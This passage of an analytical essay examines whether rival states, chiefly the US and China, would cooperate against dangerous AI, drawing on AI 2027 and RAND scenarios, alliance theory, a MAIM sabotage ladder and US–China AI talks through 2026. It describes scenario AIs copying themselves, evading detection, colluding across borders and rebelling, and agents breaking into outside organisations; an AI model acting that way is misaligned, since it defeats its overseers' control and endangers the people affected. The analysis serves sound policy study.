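"Hyperpower" could belong in either of the first two rows, because the owner may be a government or a company. Neither RAND nor CIGI offers a full scenario for the last row. Participants in Ottawa repeatedly worried about a split between people who adopt AI and those who oppose it. Some imagined violent opponents on one side and people who worship an ASI on the other, much like de Garis's Terrans and Cosmists. But the participants treated this split as a problem within countries rather than a new basis for alliances.

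### How much a scenario can prove

A scenario can show that an outcome makes sense and which assumptions it needs. *AI 2027*, for example, describes a way AIs could cooperate across borders even though their owners are enemies. The later scenario is more informative because it changes only a few assumptions and the AIs form different alliances.

Scenarios can't show how likely an outcome is, and a chain of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. Suppose each of the four assumptions behind "The AGI Coup" has a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. These percentages are invented, and AIs could also gain power in other ways.

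People tend to make the opposite mistake, because details make a story easier to imagine. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events can't be more likely together than either one alone.

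Several scenarios with similar plots are not independent evidence. Pavel and colleagues refer readers to *AI 2027* for a more detailed example of how AIs might collude, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota also cite it. Pavel and colleagues warn that they mostly interviewed AI experts, so their scenarios may give too much weight to technology. Historians or diplomats might have paid more attention to governments that want to stay out of a US-China conflict.

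Unlikely futures are still worth writing about. Pavel and colleagues quote Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A government that has never thought about an AI offering its services to a hostile neighbour will probably respond badly if it happens.

### *AI 2027*'s predictions so far

Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* contains dated predictions. Kokotajlo used this method in a 2021 scenario, where he correctly predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports and $100 million training runs but got many other things wrong.

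The table compares some of the newer predictions with the situation in late 2026.

| Prediction for 2026 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China |
| AI makes progress in OpenBrain's algorithms 50% faster | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in 2024–25, probably mostly because AI helps with the research |
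| One American company is 3–9 months ahead of the others | Several American companies are competing closely for the lead |
| China begins to nationalize AI research and merge its best teams | There is no public sign of such a merger, and Chinese companies still release competing models |
| The Pentagon quietly expands its work with the leading company | The Pentagon had a public fight with Anthropic, and the government briefly restricted exports of the company's best models |
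| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | As of September, there had been no mass movement, but many local protests against data centres |

METR's estimate supports the general claim that AI would noticeably speed up AI research by this time. It does not directly test the prediction about algorithms, because it concerns the models' performance and only one company.

The scenario has predicted computing power and the pace of research more accurately than the behaviour of companies and governments, which matters more for working out who will side with whom. This is unsurprising, because Kokotajlo and colleagues based their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, and no similar trend could be used to forecast a quarrel between the Pentagon and an AI company.

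In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 could hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. Real AI agents had broken into outside organisations months earlier, by the summer of 2026, though investigators found no sign that the agents they examined aimed to escape their makers permanently.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 to prevent a misunderstanding about its title. When they published the scenario, they thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but more likely than not to arrive later. They also thought AI could plausibly go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything up to five times faster or slower than in the story. In the 2026 scenario, they argue that much the same events could happen in 2030 or 2035, and that how fast AI progresses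 once it automates research matters more than the date.

AI 2027 treats its forecasts beyond 2026 as much less certain, because AI then begins to change the trends they rely on. Agent-4's rebellion and the deal between the American and Chinese AIs both come after 2026, so the scenario's accuracy so far is very little evidence of whether either will happen.

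## Whether rival states would unite in the face of AI

The players in RAND's exercise wanted China's help once they learned that a rogue AI had attacked the United States. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed a similar idea at their 1985 summit in Geneva. Gorbachev later recalled that Reagan asked him whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States, and he said it would. Reagan returned to the idea in a speech to the UN on 21 September 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987). He imagined "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if aliens threatened the world, and then suggested that war was already such a threat.

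An independent AI would be the closest real equivalent of Reagan's aliens. But unlike the aliens, it would probably come from a company in one of the rival countries, so the other could blame that country's government.

### When a common threat unites rivals

The political scientist Stephen Walt developed the best-known theory of how threats create alliances in his 1987 book *The Origins of Alliances*. After studying alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, he concluded that states usually ally against the most threatening power, which may not be the strongest. A state is more threatening if it is strong, nearby, well equipped to attack and apparently aggressive. This balance-of-threat theory explains why Western Europe sided with the United States during the Cold War, even though the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union.

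A powerful AI beyond human control could be very threatening by these standards. It might already be inside a country's computer networks and could attack without crossing a border. Its intentions would be the hardest thing to judge.

But Walt's theory predicts that each state will compare the AI with the other dangers it faces. The United States and China would ally against an AI only if both feared it more than they feared each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, his horses, guns and steel armour were about as alien to the people there as anything Reagan imagined. The Tlaxcalans fought him at first, but then joined him against their old enemies, the Aztecs, and supplied thousands of soldiers for the siege of the Aztec capital. A government that accepted an AI's help against a rival would be making the same choice as the Tlaxcalans and Vortigern.

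Walt found that states sometimes side with the power that threatens them, but this is rare and mostly happens when a state is weak and has no useful allies. Many countries that can't build advanced AI might fit that description.

Rivals sometimes unite. In 1937, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist the Japanese invasion. The two sides were fighting each other again by early 1941, and the civil war resumed after Japan's defeat. Japan was also an obvious enemy, whereas the players in RAND's exercise did not know for the first half of the game who had attacked them.

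In his 2003 article *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Alexander Wendt argued that humanity will unite even without an outside enemy. He reasoned that individuals and groups fight for recognition as equals, and that refusing to recognize them becomes more dangerous as weapons grow more destructive, until states accept a single authority with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. He guessed this would take 100 to 200 years. He answered the objection that a group needs outsiders to define itself against by saying that a world state could define itself against its own violent past.

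AI could speed up Wendt's process of world state formation by making war more destructive. But if AIs also demanded recognition, a world state that recognized only humans would give them a reason to fight it. In any case, the process is too slow to help much in a crisis within the next few years.

### Relative gains and free-riding

Rivals may refuse a deal that benefits both of them because it benefits the other side more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this in 1988 with a simple formula:

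U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a state gains from a deal, W is what its partner gains, and k measures how much the state worries about the difference. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that worry.

Suppose a joint slowdown in AI development would make the United States and China safer but also give China time to catch up, so that it might be worth 4 to the United States and 10 to China. Let k be the weight the United States gives to the gap between China's gain and its own. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 to the United States, which accepts. If k is 1, the deal is worth −2, and the United States refuses. If the slowdown also prevented a catastrophe that would do 20 units of harm to each country, the gains would be 24 and 30, and the deal would be worth 18 to the United States even with k at 1. A large enough common danger can therefore overcome the rivalry,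 provided both governments believe the danger is real.

After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump gave almost exactly this reason for refusing to slow down. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more.

Players in another RAND exercise had the same information about AI but disagreed along the same lines. In "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company then says it has already done so. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that players who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Those who worried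 more about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's.

Free-riding is another obstacle. If a few countries paid to contain a dangerous AI, every country would benefit, so each has a reason to let others pay. *Global, selective, or both?* describes a related problem, a race to the bottom in which countries neglect AI safety so that their own companies can thrive. It argues that only global agreements can prevent an arms race in AI weapons, because if one country builds them, the others have a reason to follow.

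Free-riding should be less of a problem for the most advanced AI, since the United States and China have more than 80% of the computing power and could do much alone. But relative gains matter most when there are only two main rivals. Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that they matter less as more states take part, because one state's gain then does less to weaken any other state's position.

### A peace treaty that an AI could sign

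Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, want states to reduce their rivalry before an artificial superintelligence (ASI) exists. They worry that a state might use an ASI to conquer the world, or that an ASI might do so for itself. They see the two dangers as connected, because an ASI built to defeat its owner's enemies might later turn on its owner.

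Under the treaty Carayannis and Draper propose, states would promise not to wage war on one another and would take complaints about violations to the UN. An optional protocol would commit them to ending civil wars through negotiation. A separate convention, similar to the ban on biological weapons, would prohibit cyberweapons and weapons based on AGI or ASI. The treaty would take effect once 40 UN members had ratified it.

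They expect governments to join partly out of self-interest and partly to protect their reputations. They base this on Giovanni Mantilla's research on why the United States and Britain accepted the 1949 Geneva Conventions. British officials doubted that some of the rules would work, but they wanted Britain to look like a civilized state.

Carayannis and Draper also hope the treaty would influence the ASI itself. As evidence that most of humanity wants peace, it might make an ASI hesitate to obey a government's order to attack. They also propose studying whether to let a young ASI sign the treaty as a gesture of goodwill. They acknowledge that there is probably little hope if the ASI sees the world purely in terms of power.

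The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but it didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022. The United States, China and Russia can also veto any enforcement by the Security Council. Forty countries could bring the new treaty into force without any major AI power, as happened in 2021 when the treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect without any nuclear-armed state. An ASI that learned about the treaty from human writing would presumably also learn how often states break their promises.

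### Deterrence by sabotage

Carayannis and Draper want to end the rivalry, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on it to keep governments from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of Scale AI. They expect governments to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

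Suppose China learns that the United States is close to building a superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, it could destroy China. If they keep control, they could use it to dominate China. Either way, China has a reason to stop the project. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

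1. Spying on AI developers
2. Secret sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a model or making its chips fail more often
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants
5. Attacks on many data centres, or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

They think it would be very hard to protect a project from all of this. Building a huge data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies or hackers could still get in. To keep the conflict from spreading, they recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a project follows the rules. They also suggest joint off-switches.

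Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to be temporary. They imagine that countries, once they are richer and trust each other more, would slowly build a superintelligence under international supervision and share the benefits. They want governments to tolerate only a tiny risk of losing control. Their benchmark is the limit set by Arthur Compton, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first test would set the atmosphere on fire. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10%.

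By this argument, states could restrain AI without becoming allies, but the threat of sabotage may not be very stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising, but expects it to slow progress towards advanced AI rather than stop it permanently, and warns that it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became well protected against hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack.

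Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps hide an attack. But an engineer who mistakes sabotage for a bug will fix it and carry on, and a government that suspects sabotage might retaliate for a real bug. Fearon's problem of private information also remains, because each side has to guess how close the other is to superintelligence.

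"Superintelligence Strategy", which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2025, claimed that the AI superpowers were already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters each from seeking AI dominance. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, so fear of sabotage has not visibly slowed at least one leading company. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that no government has yet felt close enough to losing everything to carry out the threat.

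### Coexistence and a security architecture

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI, and that each depends on the other. The first is a way for humans and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their lives. The second is a security architecture that keeps competing states and other actors stable enough to build such an arrangement.

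They do not expect the United States and China to become friends. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026), a note introducing a Chinese translation by a Fudan University research centre, quotes their view that both countries want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". The two countries do share that interest, but either a superintelligent AI or a victorious rival could take away a country's self-determination. A Chinese official who feared American domination and an American official who feared a rogue AI could therefore agree with the quoted statement and still want opposite policies.

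### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In their early talks on AI, American and Chinese officials did not agree on the threat. After a first high-level discussion of AI dangers in California in 2023, they met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to talk about runaway AI, but the Chinese regarded this as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

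The United States and China made more progress on the narrower question of AI's role in nuclear decisions. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary included the same point. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear decisions* (2024). But the statement required neither side to give up much, since a leader who can order a nuclear strike has little reason to hand that power to a machine. At the same meeting, Xi criticized American controls on chip exports, and Biden's team wanted the next administration to keep them.

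The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic introduced Mythos in the spring of 2026. The model's ability to break into many computer systems alarmed both governments, and officials discussed an emergency channel for AI before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. This is the best evidence for balance-of-threat theory, because the talks revived when AI seemed more dangerous. But Mythos was also an American product that could be used against China, so it gave Beijing a reason to fear the United States as well as AI.

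Distrust continued through the summer. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators interpreted American interest in talks as fear of losing the race. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. China called the accusation groundless. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* notes that Beijing also objected to safety measures that might stop it from catching up.

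Later that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of dangerous AI incidents. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals, and common threats", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he said AI should always remain under human control. That morning, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was the country's guardrail.

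At the summit, the two governments still committed in writing to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the official texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither government explained what counted as an incident or who would operate the channel. Trump said that he and Xi had spent little time discussing AI, much of it on the new name.

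It is also hard to tell how much of this agreement was due to AI. At the same summit, the two countries extended a trade truce and agreed to improve communication between their armed forces, so the AI channel could easily have been part of a general effort to avoid crises.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now.

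Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

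Trump had changed his tone since September. After the talks, he said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in her December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. The competition continued, with Washington keeping its limits on chip sales and adding restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres.

### The wider world

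Governments have worked on AI through the UN and a series of summits. The US and China both attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the British government, as host, named loss of control as one of its main concerns. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* describes two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025: a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the dialogue met for the first time in Geneva a few days later.

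At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to use common terms, make their safety assessments comparable and learn from serious incidents. Countries can use these methods, as they do in aviation safety and disease control, without needing an enemy to unite against.

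dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes Guterres as warning that power is moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons". He also said that only two countries and a few companies could turn AI into a weapon. For many governments, the most immediate outside threat may therefore be the United States, China or an AI company.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November, according to The Next Web. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. By the Barbados summit, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders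 among the signers, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain market access.

If enough large markets adopted Macron's condition, it could pressure companies whose governments had not signed. But it would not restrain an American or Chinese military project, which doesn't depend on sales in France.

### An adversary, a hazard or something to bargain over

Governments that saw AI as a common adversary would plan a joint defence. They might promise to help each other shut down dangerous systems, including those built by their own companies. If they saw AI as a shared hazard, like an accidental nuclear explosion, they would exchange warnings and agree on precautions while remaining rivals. If they saw AI mainly as something to bargain over, they would trade access to chips, models and markets for concessions.

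| Act | Main content | AI treated mainly as |
|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Hazard |
| US–China channel, September 2026 | The two governments communicate about AI incidents | Hazard |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The two governments discuss risks and benefits | Hazard, possibly something to bargain over |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | By Bessent's account, humans take part in military decisions | Hazard |
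| Paris Call, November 2026 | Signers support testing and share alerts | Hazard |
| Guterres's call, November 2026 | Countries would agree on a framework for managing risks | Hazard |

Chip controls and the dispute over distillation show that the United States and China also treat AI as a source of power that each wants to deny the other. None of the acts in the table involves treating AI as a party to negotiate with. Only Carayannis and Draper suggest that an AI might one day sign an agreement.

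The closest precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. The agreement made accidental war less likely without making the two countries allies. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* suggests that the instinct for self-preservation could bring the United States and China closer than that, though it describes international efforts so far as mostly disjointed and reactive.

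An AI incident could be harder to explain than a nuclear accident. Suppose Washington uses the new channel to tell Beijing that an American company's AI agent has broken into a Chinese power grid and that nobody ordered it to. Washington would say the same if it had ordered the attack. To prove its innocence, it might have to share the agent's records and details of how the model works, which would help a rival it is trying to stay ahead of.

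If the company couldn't stop the agent, the two governments would also have to decide during the attack who could enter whose networks and which systems to turn off. The September texts commit them to a means of communication, but not to helping each other.
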